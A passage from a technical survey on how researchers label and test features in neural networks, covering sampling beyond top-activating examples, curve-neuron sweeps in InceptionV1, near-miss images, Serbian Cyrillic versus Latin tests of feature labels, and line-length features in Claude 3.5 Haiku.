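| Random activating | 0.76 | 0.74 | sometimes misses a clear pattern |
| From each decile | 0.77 | 0.74 | sometimes too broad to be useful |

Top-activating examples produced concise, specific labels that were better at ruling out inactive texts but failed more often on texts that activated the feature weakly. One such label described a buffer as something that separates or protects, such as a physical barrier, a chemical or computer memory. A random sample showed that the feature was also active on "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. Under the narrow label, every activation on "Buffy" had counted as a false alarm by the feature. That label scored 0.80 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, while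 the broader label from the random sample scored 0.95 and 0.93.

For another feature, the top examples produced a better label. It described food and eating, often with a mention of leftovers, and scored 0.89 on both fuzzing and detection. From a random sample, the labeling model produced a vague description of tokens near prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity. That label scored 0.57 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection, barely better than guessing.

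The wider samples have a small average advantage of at most 0.04, compared with a range of 0.64 to 0.83 on fuzzing for the middle half of the labels from top examples. The test also favors broad labels, because half of its active texts come from the weaker half of the activations. If some weak activations are noise, as the poorer fit Templeton and colleagues found there might suggest, a label can score higher by describing noise. But testing only on strong activations would have completely hidden how narrow the "buffer" label is. A sensible compromise is to show the labeling model both kinds of example and report scores separately for strong and weak activations.

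Some recent work mixes examples of different activation strengths. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a pipeline that gives the labeling model up to ten top-activating examples and five from each quarter of the activation range. It also tests labels on texts where the feature is inactive but a similar one is active, which is a harder test than random text. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the labeling model receives documents grouped by activation strength, along with a group of inactive ones. The scoring model then predicts which group a document came from, so the label has to account for how strongly the feature responds as well as whether it does.

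### Biases in the middle of the range

Image models show more clearly what the top examples leave out. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) introduced an automatic labeling method for image networks and checked the labels against images beyond the usual top five or ten. The labels fit the top 0.1% of images quite well, but many images in the top 1% and 5% were only slightly related to the label. Labels for simple properties such as colors fit these larger sets better. One reason is that the image collection had too few examples of each complex concept to fill the top 5%.

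In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) divided the activations of each neuron in an image classifier into five ranges and labeled each range separately. One neuron responded to streets in all five ranges, but in more specific settings as the activation rose. Another had labels as different as windmill, closet and amusement park. Earlier work had found unrelated concepts in the labels of 31% of neurons at the highest activations. La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 neurons over the full range of activations and found unrelated concepts in the labels of about 85%.

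That figure needs some caution because five labels offer more chances of a mismatch than one, and the judgments were subjective. The lowest range also had almost no specific meaning. In 93% of cases, its label was one of a few generic combinations, such as "black or blue or grey", which the method also gives to untrained networks.

Language models seem to have similar neurons. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) sorted news stories by the activation of single neurons in a Llama model. For neuron 1525, stories near the middle of the range were about computer chips. Those near the top mixed technology with business, such as the price of a Wi-Fi subscription, and those near the bottom included stories about a marathon and an election. The top-activating examples alone would suggest a label about the technology business, and the chip stories would look like an exception.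 However, the paper shows only three stories per range, and some fit their category loosely.

The best demonstration used a bias the researchers created themselves. O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024), in *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, trained a small network to classify white shapes on a black background as squares, ovals or hearts. In about 60% of the training images, each shape had its own position, with squares on the left, ovals in the middle and hearts on the right. The researchers then examined the output neuron for "square", whose activation is positive when the evidence favors a square and negative when it does not.

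The six top-activating images were all large squares, with no apparent bias toward the left. Someone labeling the neuron from these images might add size to the label but would have no reason to mention position. The researchers then took six random images with activations near zero. Three were non-squares on the left, which the network had learned to associate with squares, and the others included squares away from the left. Near zero, the evidence from shape is weak or conflicting, so position can be the deciding factor.

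The six images only illustrate the idea, but the researchers also used it to correct biases that networks learn from photographs. In the CelebA set of celebrity portraits, 14% of the training images showed blond women and only 1% showed blond men. A network trained to classify hair color had learned to associate blond hair with feminine features. O'Mahony and colleagues collected the images with activations near zero, removed those with doubtful labels and sorted the rest into clusters. One cluster consisted of blond people with short hair and masculine features. Retraining only the network's last layer on a balanced selection from the clusters raised accuracy on the group it classified least accurately from 47.8% to 85.5%, although average accuracy fell from 95.4% to 90.9%. On a second set of images, in which water birds mostly appear against water, accuracy on the lowest-scoring group rose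 from 68.4% to 87.8%.

These gains are good evidence that mid-range images contained the exceptions needed to weaken the association. But the method has only been shown to work for output neurons, whose intended meaning is known in advance. A feature in the middle of a network has no official label to compare with the images. A sparse-autoencoder feature also has no negative values, so its nearest equivalent to the region around zero is a mixture of inputs that activate it weakly and inputs that don't activate it but resemble those that do.

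### Confounds that remain

Reading more varied examples can correct a label that fits only one corpus, like "song titles", or only the strongest activations, like "buffer". To correct the first kind of label, the researcher should keep a separate list for each corpus, because examples from the corpus with the strongest activations could fill a pooled list and hide the disagreement between corpora.

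Neither check helps if two properties occur together in every corpus, like apologies that always contain "sorry". La Rosa and colleagues mention a neuron that might respond to airplanes or only to airplanes in the sky. Most airplane photographs in any collection include sky, so agreement between four collections would add little support for the label "airplanes". A larger search might find some airplanes in hangars, but if the neuron responded weakly to them, the cause could be the missing sky, the indoor lighting, the camera angle or the clutter around the airplane.

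The "buffer" feature still has the same problem with its improved label. The broader label covers words about separation, including "zones" and "cushions", along with "buff" and "Buffy". Many of these words share the letters "buff", so the feature may respond to spelling, meaning or both. Ordinary text rarely contains two sentences that differ only in whether they say "buffer" or "cushion", but a researcher can easily write them.

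## Drawn shapes and natural photographs in image models

Images are easier to control than sentences. A program can rotate a drawn arc by one degree without changing anything else, whereas replacing "buffer" with "cushion" changes the spelling, the length and often the tone. One of the most thorough tests of a learned feature with systematically varied stimuli therefore comes from an image model. In 2020, interpretability researchers published a long study of neurons that respond to curves in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. They chose curves partly because some colleagues doubted that neurons represent anything meaningful, and partly because curves are simple to draw.

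### A neuron that could pass for a clock detector

InceptionV1 applies each neuron at many positions in an image, and at each position the activation depends on one patch of it. The team concentrated on ten neurons in layer 3b and did the most laborious work on neuron 379, or 3b:379. Many of the patches that activate it most strongly show clocks, so someone could reasonably label it "clocks" from those patches. But the activation is a single number for the whole patch, so we can't tell from it whether the hands, the numerals or the round rim produced it.

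As a first check, the researchers sampled patches from the whole range of the neuron's pre-ReLU values, which can be negative and show how close an inactive neuron came to activating. The value averaged about −200 and was positive for only 11% of patches. Clear curves in one orientation produced the highest values, and curves that were too flat or slightly rotated produced weakly positive ones. Patches with values near zero mostly had straight lines or no arc. The most negative values came from curves rotated more than 45 degrees from the preferred orientation, which would be unexpected if the neuron detected clocks.

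One member of the team then sorted more than 800 patches by hand, without seeing their activations, into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and opposing curves (those turned by more than 45 degrees). The sample had a fixed number of patches from each band of activation. The groups separated cleanly by activation, though many patches labeled as unrelated or opposing still activated the neuron. The researchers traced those activations back to the contributing neurons in the previous layer and in many cases found a faint curve that the labeler had overlooked. By then the labeler was seeing afterimages of curves and could not always tell a faint curve from an illusion.

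Strong activations are so rare that they would hardly register in a simple count of patches. The team therefore weighted each activation level a by its size as well as its probability p(a):

contribution of level a = a × p(a)

Expected activation weights each activation by how often it occurs, so an activation of 400 in one patch out of 1,000 counts as much as an activation of 4 in one patch out of ten. Curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the neuron's expected activation. The researchers attribute the rest to labeling errors and noisy images. The faint curves they found make this plausible, but the explanation has to account for nearly half of the expected activation.

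The hand-labeled patches could not show how often the neuron misses a curve. After adjusting for how common inactive patches are, most patches labeled as curves activated the neuron weakly or not at all, but labeling errors alone could produce this result. Suppose one patch in 1,000 contains a real curve and activates the neuron strongly, and the labeler mistakes 1% of the other 999 for curves. About ten of the eleven patches labeled as curves would then be inactive, even though the neuron had missed no real curves. The team therefore chose not to publish a miss rate and moved on to stimuli whose properties they had set themselves.

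### Drawing the curves

Before testing drawn shapes, they rotated natural images and recorded all ten neurons. Each neuron's activation followed a bell curve centered on its preferred orientation, and as one neuron's activation fell, the next one's rose.

The main sweep used curves drawn from scratch, in a grid covering every combination of orientation and curvature. These drawings activated 3b:379 at up to 24 standard deviations above its average on natural images. A bare arc has no hands or numerals, so the label "clocks" would not predict such a strong response, while "curves in this orientation" does.

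The grid also showed an interaction between orientation and curvature. The neuron tolerates a wide range of orientations when the curve bends tightly and only a narrow range when it is almost straight. The researchers attribute this to geometry, since a tightly bent arc contains many orientations and a full circle contains all of them. If they had varied orientation at a single curvature, the width of the tuning curve would have depended on the curvature they chose. Changing the curve's color or filling in the shape made little difference.

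Straight edges in the right orientation activate the neuron a little, so another possible label was "any shape with parts pointing the right way." To test this label, the team repeated the sweep with angles, each made of two straight lines. The neuron responded when either line lay along the direction of its preferred curve, and most strongly when both did, which is where an angle most resembles a curve. The team then rounded the corner step by step until the angle became an arc. The strongest response rose at every step, so roundness itself contributes to the activation.

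### What the label leaves out

The sweep also showed that, within the region of strong responses, tiny changes in orientation or curvature could change the activation dramatically. Two drawings that a person can barely tell apart could differ in activation by several standard deviations. The researchers call the neurons fragile and found similar behavior as early as the network's second layer. A list of top-activating examples would not reveal this, because a corpus hardly ever contains two photographs that differ only by a degree of rotation. "Curves in this orientation" is still a good description of what tends to activate 3b:379, but a particular curve in that orientation may not activate it.

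Another surprise came from optimized images, which an algorithm computes by adjusting pixels until the activation is as high as possible. For curve neurons, these images show curves with short lines sticking out at right angles. Researchers would not have thought to include such lines in a sweep. One of the team's hypotheses is that real curves often have them, for example the spokes of a wheel or the marks around a clock face. If the marks add slightly to the response, they could also explain why clocks are so common among the top examples, just as "sorry" can be among those of a feature for apologies.

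The team concluded that one neuron in the next layer, 4a:406, is better thought of as a detector of circles tilted in three dimensions than as a curve detector. In the sweep of flat drawn arcs, which could not vary this tilt, it looked like a detector of upward-facing curves with puzzling extra responses at two other angles. Its examples from the dataset, however, were the tops of cups and pans seen at a slant.

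The researchers say they understood the basics of 3b:379 at first glance, from optimized images and dataset examples. The sweep confirmed the label they already had, ruled out rival labels, and showed how the response changes between the extremes. That detail became useful in the follow-up, *Curve Circuits*, in which Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) set the weights of artificial curve neurons by hand. To check their work, they ran the same kind of sweep on the artificial and original neurons, and found that the artificial ones approximated the originals across a range of radii and orientations.

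### Sweeps on newer vision models

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, later trained sparse autoencoders on the early layers of the same network and found additional curve features that fill gaps in the family of curve-detecting neurons.

Most newer image models are vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes sparse-autoencoder features from three vision transformers, and the researchers labeled about 6,600 of these features by hand. During inspection, they noticed some that seemed to respond to curves, so they measured how strongly those features activated on curves at every angle. Each curve feature in the second layer responded consistently to one range of angles, and together these features covered all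 angles.

In the same work, a first-layer feature responds to L-shaped corners only when the patch grid doesn't split them between patches. Its top-activating examples are all corners, so a label based on them would likely be "L-shaped corner", which omits this condition. Sliding one drawn corner across the image a few pixels at a time would reveal it.

A larger sweep appears in Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026), in *IRIS*, who borrowed striped gratings from the neuroscience experiments described earlier. They used 36 orientations, five stripe widths and four phases (shifts of the stripes sideways), or 720 images per model. For each unit they averaged over the phases, kept the stripe width with the sharpest tuning, and computed an index of selectivity from the responses r at each orientation θ:

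selectivity = |Σ r(θ) e^(2iθ)| / Σ r(θ)

The formula represents each response as an arrow whose length is r and whose direction is twice the orientation. The orientation is doubled because a grating turned by 180 degrees is the same grating. The index is 0 if the unit responds equally to all orientations, because the arrows cancel, and 1 if it responds to only one. To decide whether a value was higher than chance, the researchers shuffled the orientation labels and recomputed the index. They again kept the best of the five stripe widths, because otherwise choosing the best of five would have made many unselective units look selective.

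Many units in the early and middle layers passed, including sparse-autoencoder features, and their tuning was about as sharp as that of neurons in the primary visual cortex. But the index does not measure the size of the effect, because Mohan and colleagues subtract a unit's lowest response before computing it. A unit whose response goes from 100 to 101 can score as high as one that goes from 0 to 1. They acknowledge that gratings do not capture how a model handles orientation in natural images. A feature for window blinds might pass this test, and looking at its top-activating photographs would be the quickest way to discover that it responds to blinds.

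Even a simple grating has several properties to vary, so researchers test only some of the combinations. For models of the mouse visual cortex, *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (2026) describes testing every combination of orientation, phase and stripe width, then varying contrast only at each unit's preferred orientation and stripe width. This requires fewer images but would miss an interaction between contrast and orientation.

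### What people can predict from example images

If a set of images explains a unit well, a person who has studied them should be able to predict how the unit responds to new ones. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this on InceptionV1, a convolutional neural network (CNN) for images, in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). Participants studied reference images for a unit and then chose which of two new photographs activated it strongly. The references were either images optimized to activate the unit or the photographs that activated it most, usually shown alongside images that activated it least.

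Participants chose correctly 82% of the time with optimized images and 92% of the time with natural photographs. They were also faster and more confident with the photographs. Experts did no better than laypeople, and photographs still helped more than optimized images even for units that researchers had selected for their clear optimized images. With only one reference image, accuracy fell to 65% for optimized images and 73% for photographs.

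Borowski and colleagues made the task easy because they wanted to know the best that people could achieve. They drew the two new photographs from opposite extremes of the unit's activation. The score is therefore a weak test of a label. Someone who wrongly believed that 3b:379 detected clocks would still answer correctly by picking the photograph of a clock over one without any curves.

A second, more demanding experiment comes from Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a square patch covering a different part. They placed one patch where it reduced the activation most and the other where it reduced it least. Participants had to say which copy activated the unit more. To answer reliably, they needed to know which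 part of the photograph activated the unit.

| Reference images | Choosing between two photographs | Choosing between two covered copies |
|---|---|---|
| None | close to 50% | 60% |
| Optimized images | 82% | about 67% |
| Top-activating photographs | 92% | about 66% |

The natural photographs no longer had an advantage, and no other kind of image worked much better. A mixture of both kinds gave similar results, as did photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch. The two lead researchers also took the test and scored only one to six percentage points higher than the online participants. A person with no reference images and no knowledge of the unit would have scored 63% by always choosing the copy with the main object uncovered. The reference images raised accuracy only a few points above that.

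Neither experiment shows how useful controlled stimuli are. Natural images were better evidence than synthetic ones in the first, and synthetic images showed no special causal value in the second, but those synthetic images were optimized. The algorithm changes all the pixels at once in whatever way raises the activation, without holding any property fixed. Like a top-activating photograph, an optimized image shows one extreme of the unit's response and leaves the viewer to guess which of its properties matter. No participant in either experiment saw a sweep, a tuning curve or a pair of reference images that differed in one property.

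The question in the second experiment came closest to a controlled stimulus, because the two copies differed only in the position of the patch. When Zimmermann and colleagues asked about a specific change, people who had studied top-activating photographs did much worse than they had on whole images. This result is better evidence about the limits of reading examples than about the value of building stimuli.

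### Can a network treat synthetic images differently?

An optimized image can also misrepresent what a unit responds to in photographs, and drawn shapes may have the same weakness. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) built a network in which one unit responds to feathers in natural photographs but has a donut as its optimized image. They added a small classifier that was 99.5% accurate at distinguishing photographs from images being optimized. The unit takes its value from a source that responds to feathers when the classifier detects a photograph, and from one that responds to donuts otherwise. This method could give every unit in the last layer the wrong optimized image, or even the Mona Lisa, while lowering the network's accuracy on photographs only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A second method, which needed no classifier, made the optimized images of all 512 units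 in one layer of another network nearly identical without changing that network's accuracy.

This happens so completely only if someone sabotages the network. But Geirhos and colleagues also found that in ordinary networks, optimized images mostly activate different intermediate units than natural images of the same class do. An optimized image can therefore be a poor guide to how even an untampered network processes photographs.

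The same worry applies to a black arc drawn by a program, especially when the response is 24 standard deviations above average. The conclusion about 3b:379 is more secure because the rotated photographs and the hand-sorted patches support the same label as the drawings.

### Near-miss images

Researchers can also get some of the benefit of controlled stimuli without making any images, by searching the corpus for photographs that closely resemble the top-activating examples but do not activate the feature. Whatever the two sets share cannot be enough to activate the feature.

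Kalibhat, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations*, built this into an automatic method called FALCON. It works in three stages:

1. Crop each top-activating image to the region that matters most for the feature, and find the best-fitting captions in a collection of 400 million captioned images. The matching uses CLIP, a network that turns images and texts into comparable lists of numbers.
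2. Score each word by how well its captions fit, averaged over the images, and keep the words with high scores.
3. Find images on which this feature is low but the network's other features have nearly the same pattern as before. Extract words from these images in the same way, and delete them from the label.

For one feature, the top images showed komondors, large white dogs with mop-like coats. The first two stages produced the words "white", "dog", "shaggy", "coat", "komondor" and "corded". The near misses were other white dogs, so the third stage deleted "white" and "dog".

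In a survey covering 115 features, participants saw both sets of images and chose the label that best described the first set but not the second. They chose FALCON's label 86% of the time, against 13% for the better of two older methods. This criterion favors FALCON because, unlike the older methods, it uses the second set to write its labels. The survey also did not test whether the labels predict a feature's activation on new images. Kalibhat and colleagues found that fewer than 20% of individual features had enough strong, coherent examples for FALCON to label. *CoSy* (2024), an evaluation of several labeling methods, could apply FALCON to only some layers of a small network.

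Deleting words is also a blunt instrument. The near misses prove that being a white dog isn't enough to activate the feature, but not that being a dog is irrelevant. With "dog" gone, most of the remaining words would fit a mop. Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, replaced the deletion with a subtraction that can be partial. They pair each top-activating image x⁺ with its most similar image x⁻ among those that activate the feature less than average. If φ is the list of numbers CLIP computes for an image, scaled to length 1, the adjusted list is

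v = φ(x⁺) − γ ⟨φ(x⁺), φ(x⁻)⟩ φ(x⁻)

The product in angle brackets measures how similar the two images are, and γ sets how much of the shared content to remove, from none at 0 to all at 1. The method averages v over the pairs, giving more weight to stronger activations, and picks the candidate label whose CLIP list is closest to the result.

One tested feature responds to cartons, but labels based on its top images alone can be "cat" because cats often sit in cartons. Another feature has spiders in nearly all its top images. Older methods labeled it "spider" or "garden spider", while the subtraction gave "spider web", because the near misses contained spiders and insects but no webs.

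To check the labels, Bouanani and colleagues used an image generator to make pictures of each label and measured the feature's average activation on them, as a share of its maximum on real images. This test can reveal labels that don't match what the feature responds to. For one set of sparse-autoencoder features, the average was 57% with the subtraction and 50% with the method it extends. Across all four networks and sets of candidate labels, the relative gain was 14%. Near misses also made the candidate labels more varied when a language model that accepts images wrote them. For 200 features, it produced 529 different labels out of 600, up from 390 when it had only top-activating images.

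The subtraction can go too far. For a feature that responds to elephants, the near misses were other animals from the same habitat. Subtracting everything they shared with the elephants removed the idea of an animal, and the chosen label was "elephant tree", a plant. With γ at 0.5, the label became "African elephant". The same problem appeared in photographs of skin lesions, which look so alike that the top images and near misses had an average similarity of 0.96. The label score there was 21.6% with full subtraction and 25.3% with half subtraction.

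In the two-by-two design described earlier, a near miss fills one more cell. The top images show a cat in a carton, and the near miss shows a cat without a carton. If the feature is inactive on the near miss, "cat" is wrong, but "carton" and "cat in a carton" remain possible. To separate them, the researcher needs a carton without a cat. For the spider-web feature, the fifth-ranked image happened to be the equivalent, a web without a spider. If the corpus contains no such image, someone has to make one. Near misses also differ from the top images in many small ways, because they are only the most similar photographs available.

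*From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurement of how much low-activation images help. Its test resembles the one by Borowski and colleagues, but the questions were much harder and a language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, answered them instead of human participants. The two test photographs in each question were similar overall but differed strongly in the feature's activation, so a vague idea of the subject was little help. The language model answered five questions for each of 1,000 sparse-autoencoder features per dataset. The table gives the share of correct answers for features from one vision model, DINOv3. The bird and car datasets require fine distinctions between species or car models, while ImageNet covers a broad range of objects.

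| Evidence about the feature | Birds | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label written from top-activating images | 62.8% | 61.5% | 74.1% |
| Top-activating images | 66.3% | 67.4% | 74.7% |
| Top-activating and low-activation images | 73.0% | 73.2% | 76.9% |
| Both, plus edited reconstructions | 74.8% | 74.3% | 76.2% |

Low-activation images improved the answers by about six points on birds and cars and by two on ImageNet. The written labels did worst in every column, although the same model had written them from the top-activating images. The model evidently loses some of what the images contain when it condenses them into words.

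The edited reconstructions in the last row are closer to a sweep. Gu and colleagues increase or decrease one feature inside the network and use a second network to turn the altered activations back into a picture. For one bird feature, it was unclear from the top and low-activation images whether it responded to pale tail feathers, the pose of the tail, or birds in flight. In the reconstructions, raising the feature turned the tail white. Adding these pictures raised accuracy by only one or two points on birds and cars and lowered it slightly on ImageNet. The edits are also imprecise. In a check on features of this kind, only 64% of edits moved the feature's activation in the intended direction.

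## Changing one property of a text at a time

Pixel values can change by small amounts, so a photograph can become a drawing in ten steps. Text consists of separate tokens, and no word lies halfway between "cat" and "dog". Many of the properties named in labels for language-model features, such as apologies, sarcasm or deception, also have no natural scale.

A single edit, such as replacing "buffer" with "cushion", also tends to change several properties at once. Translation changes even more, including the vocabulary, word order and sometimes the alphabet.

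A good controlled experiment on text depends on finding a property that can be changed on its own. A few languages are written in two alphabets, so the letters can change while the words stay the same. Other properties are quantities, such as the length of a line or a number in a sentence, and a program can step through their values.

### One language in two alphabets

Serbian speakers use both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet, and a fixed rule converts Cyrillic text to Latin without losing information. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) uses this to test automatic labels. The two versions of a sentence have the same words in the same order, so a feature labeled with a topic should respond to both or to neither.

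The experiment started with 300 professionally translated sentences from the FLORES+ collection, about 100 each from news, children's textbooks and travel guides. Each sentence appears in English, Russian, Serbian in Cyrillic script and Serbian in Latin script. Each of these four versions is accompanied by a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence of similar length in the same language and script, which makes 300 × 4 × 3 = 3,600 texts in a factorial design like the one described earlier.

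Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the English paraphrases and translated them into Russian and Serbian. Two native speakers of each language then checked whether the paraphrases kept the meaning and sounded natural, and rewrote those that didn't. They accepted 96% of the English paraphrases, 91% of the Russian and 71% of the Serbian, though the typical correction changed only one to three words. The main Serbian results come from the professional translations, which reduces the risk that awkward Serbian was a confound, and the paraphrases gave similar results.

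Karne ran the texts through Gemma-3-27B, with a public dictionary of 16,384 features for each layer, and recorded which features were active on the last token. The overlap between the active features of two texts, A and B, is the number they share divided by the number active on at least one of them:

overlap = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The table gives the average over all layers of the model.

| What differs between the two texts | Texts compared | Overlap |
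|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Serbian Cyrillic and Serbian Latin | 0.73 |
| Wording | English original and English paraphrase | 0.63 |
| Language and wording | Serbian Cyrillic and Russian | 0.50 |
| Alphabet, language and wording | English original and Russian paraphrase | 0.39 |
| All of these and meaning | English original and unrelated Russian sentence | 0.13 |

If two texts each have 22 active features, about the average in one middle layer, an overlap of 0.39 means they share about 12 features, and 0.13 means they share about five. Many features therefore respond to something that stays the same when the alphabet, language and wording change, most likely meaning. The overlap was highest in the lower-middle layers, where it reached 0.57.

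Versions of a text that differed only in alphabet shared about 19 of 22 features. The other three or four matter for labeling because a label that names a topic does not explain why they differ.

### Features that miss Serbian

To test the labels, Karne looked for features that were active on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase of a sentence. Since those two texts share little besides their meaning, such a feature is a good candidate for a topic label. The labels came from Neuronpedia, which had them for four layers. A language model kept only the labels about content and discarded about a third, mostly those about spelling, formatting or specific tokens. A feature for Cyrillic letters, for example, ought to be inactive on Latin text.

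This left a pool of pairs, each consisting of a feature i and a sentence s. If s_c is the sentence in form c, the miss rate for that form is

miss rate(c) = (number of pairs with fᵢ(s_c) = 0) / (number of pairs in the pool)

At layer 53, the pool had 1,392 pairs from 555 features. The table gives the miss rates for labels written by Claude Sonnet.

| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian Latin | Serbian Cyrillic | Cyrillic ÷ Latin |
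|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% | 1.02 |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% | 1.11 |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% | 1.17 |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% | 1.35 |

The alphabet made almost no difference at layer 16, but by layer 53 the features missed Serbian Cyrillic about a third more often than Serbian Latin (95% confidence interval for the ratio, 1.23 to 1.48). With labels from a different model, Gemini Flash Lite, the ratio was 1.36. The ratio also grew with depth in two smaller Gemma models, to 1.33 in one and 1.18 in the other. The features were still far more active on the Serbian translations than on unrelated text, where they were inactive about 95% of the time at layer 53.

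A feature labeled "Olympic athletes" was active on a sentence about Maciej Krezel, a visually impaired Polish skier, in English, Russian and Serbian Latin, but not in Serbian Cyrillic. (The label is a loose fit even in English, since visually impaired skiers compete in the Paralympics.) A feature labeled "mice" was likewise inactive on the Serbian Cyrillic version of a sentence about diabetic mice. Some features failed on the Latin version instead. One labeled "ceremony" was active on a sentence about crowds watching a ceremony on screens in Rome when it was written in Serbian Cyrillic, but not in Serbian Latin.

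Karne suggests that features are less reliable on forms of text that were rare in training. English is the main language of 40–45% of pages in a large public web crawl, Russian of 6–7%, and Serbian of less than 0.3%. By an older estimate, about 70% of Serbian usage is in Latin script. The miss rates at layer 53 follow the same order, from English to Serbian Cyrillic. But four forms are too few to establish the cause, and nobody outside Google knows exactly what Gemma's training data contained.

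Top-activating examples would not have revealed any of this. A list of 20 passages about athletes supports the label "Olympic athletes" whether or not the feature responds to Serbian text, and a corpus that is mostly English will rarely put a Serbian passage on the list. Even if one did appear, it would only show that the feature can respond to Serbian. Karne proposes taking examples from several languages, which might make labels more accurate, but finding the texts a feature misses still requires choosing texts for their content.

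### How much of the gap comes from the alphabet

The difference between English and Serbian is partly due to how the features were selected. Every feature in the pool was already active on the English original, and the paraphrases had to keep names, numbers and technical terms unchanged, which gave the English paraphrase an advantage over the Serbian translation. At layer 53 the average miss rate for Serbian was about four times the rate for English paraphrases, and Karne treats such gaps as upper bounds.

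The comparison between the two alphabets avoids this problem because neither Serbian version was used in the selection. If anything, using Russian should have favored Serbian Cyrillic, since the two languages are related and have similar alphabets, yet Cyrillic still had more misses.

Even this edit changes more than the shapes of the letters. The average sentence is 39.5 tokens long in Serbian Latin and 45.0 in Serbian Cyrillic, so the model receives the same words split into more, shorter pieces in Cyrillic. Karne found that differences in token count explained only about 3% of the variation in overlap between the two versions, but this check covered the overlap of whole feature sets, not the misses at layer 53.

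Reading only the last token is a more serious limitation. In most of these sentences, the last token is presumably a full stop. A feature for athletes might be active on the word for "skier" but no longer active by the end of the sentence, and the experiment would count this as a miss. Checking every token would probably reveal fewer misses, but these results don't show how many fewer. The information might also be present in another feature. Karne suggests that a more general feature could take over in Serbian, much as the feature for "short" takes over from the one for "starts with S". The model would then still have the information, but a person relying on the original feature would miss the case.

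The most important qualification comes from Karne's own inspection of 60 misses. The label described the feature's top-activating examples at least partly in 92% of them, but the labeled concept was at least partly present in only 58% of the missed sentences. A feature labeled "emergency preparedness" counted as missing a sentence about negotiations with prisoners, and one labeled "news and politics" as missing a sentence about suspected bird flu. In such cases the label correctly predicts that the feature will be inactive in Serbian. The error is a false alarm in English and Russian, where the feature was active on a sentence without the labeled property.

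The miss rates in the table therefore don't measure how often a labeled concept goes undetected. Estimating that would also require judging whether the concept was present in the sentences that did activate the feature in Serbian. The evidence that these features respond differently to the same words in different alphabets is much stronger, because it doesn't depend on the labels. In both kinds of case, a label that fit the top examples was a poor guide to the feature's activation on other text.

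### Counting the characters in a line

Line length can be measured exactly and changed without changing any words. Emails, source code and court rulings often have a fixed maximum line width, and a language model continuing such a text has to predict where each line will end. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

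In one prompt, the line limit was 50 characters and the current line had 42, leaving room for eight more. The next word, "aluminum", needed ten with its space and full stop, so the model correctly started a new line. To do this, it must track several quantities, even though its input tokens don't include character counts.

The researchers removed all line breaks from a collection of prose and put them back at a chosen width, repeating this for 28 widths from 15 to 150 characters in steps of five. They then averaged each feature's activation at each character count, the number of characters since the last line break. The features came from a dictionary of 10 million learned by a close relative of a sparse autoencoder.

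Ten features had smooth tuning curves with clear peaks at different character counts. For example, one was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. For most counts, two features were active together, and their relative strengths indicated the count more precisely than either one alone. The curve neurons in InceptionV1 divide up orientations similarly. The tuning curves also became wider as the count rose, so the features distinguished 10 characters from 15 better than 110 from 115.

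Before running these tests, Gurnee and colleagues had looked through activating examples and seen dozens of features that were "vaguely about newlines and linebroken text". They could not tell the features apart until they used the synthetic data. An example shows a passage with one word highlighted, so the reader would have to count the characters before that word in many examples to notice that the total was always between 35 and 55.

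Patient counting might still give the wrong answer, because the relevant quantities are confounded in any set of documents with the same line width. If i is the character count and k is the width, then

characters remaining = k − i

In a text with 80-character lines, a feature that is active 75 characters into a line could represent either the number of characters so far or the space remaining. Rewrapping the same text to a width of 120 distinguishes the two, because a feature for the character count would still be active near character 75, while one for the remaining space would be active near 115. The model has both kinds of features, as well as features for the line width itself, which are active on the line breaks.

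To study the final decision, the researchers varied the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word together. One kind of feature was active near the end of a line regardless of the next word. A second kind was active only if the next word was too long to fit, and a third only if it just barely fit. The second and third kinds depend on both quantities, so varying only one could have led to a misleading label.

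The tuning curves alone can't show that the model counts characters rather than tokens, since both totals rise together along a line of text. Gurnee and colleagues resolved this by examining the calculation inside the model. It multiplies the number of tokens by an average length of about four characters, then corrects for tokens that are longer or shorter than usual. "Character count" is therefore a fair label, although the features respond to an estimate of the count.

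In ordinary text, some of the components that find the previous line break also respond to the string "@@", which appears in records of source code changes where a count might sensibly restart. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the prompt about aluminum without changing the line length, the model no longer predicted the line break properly. They also tested 180 two-character strings in the same positions. Most had only a moderate effect, and most of the few very disruptive ones looked like code. The test measured the model's predictions and attention, not the ten features, but a label such as "characters since the last line break" probably needs an exception for these strings.

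The researchers had first tried to work without learned features. This went badly because they had not thought to separate line width from character count, or to look for the width on the line breaks. They found the right quantities to vary by looking at the features.

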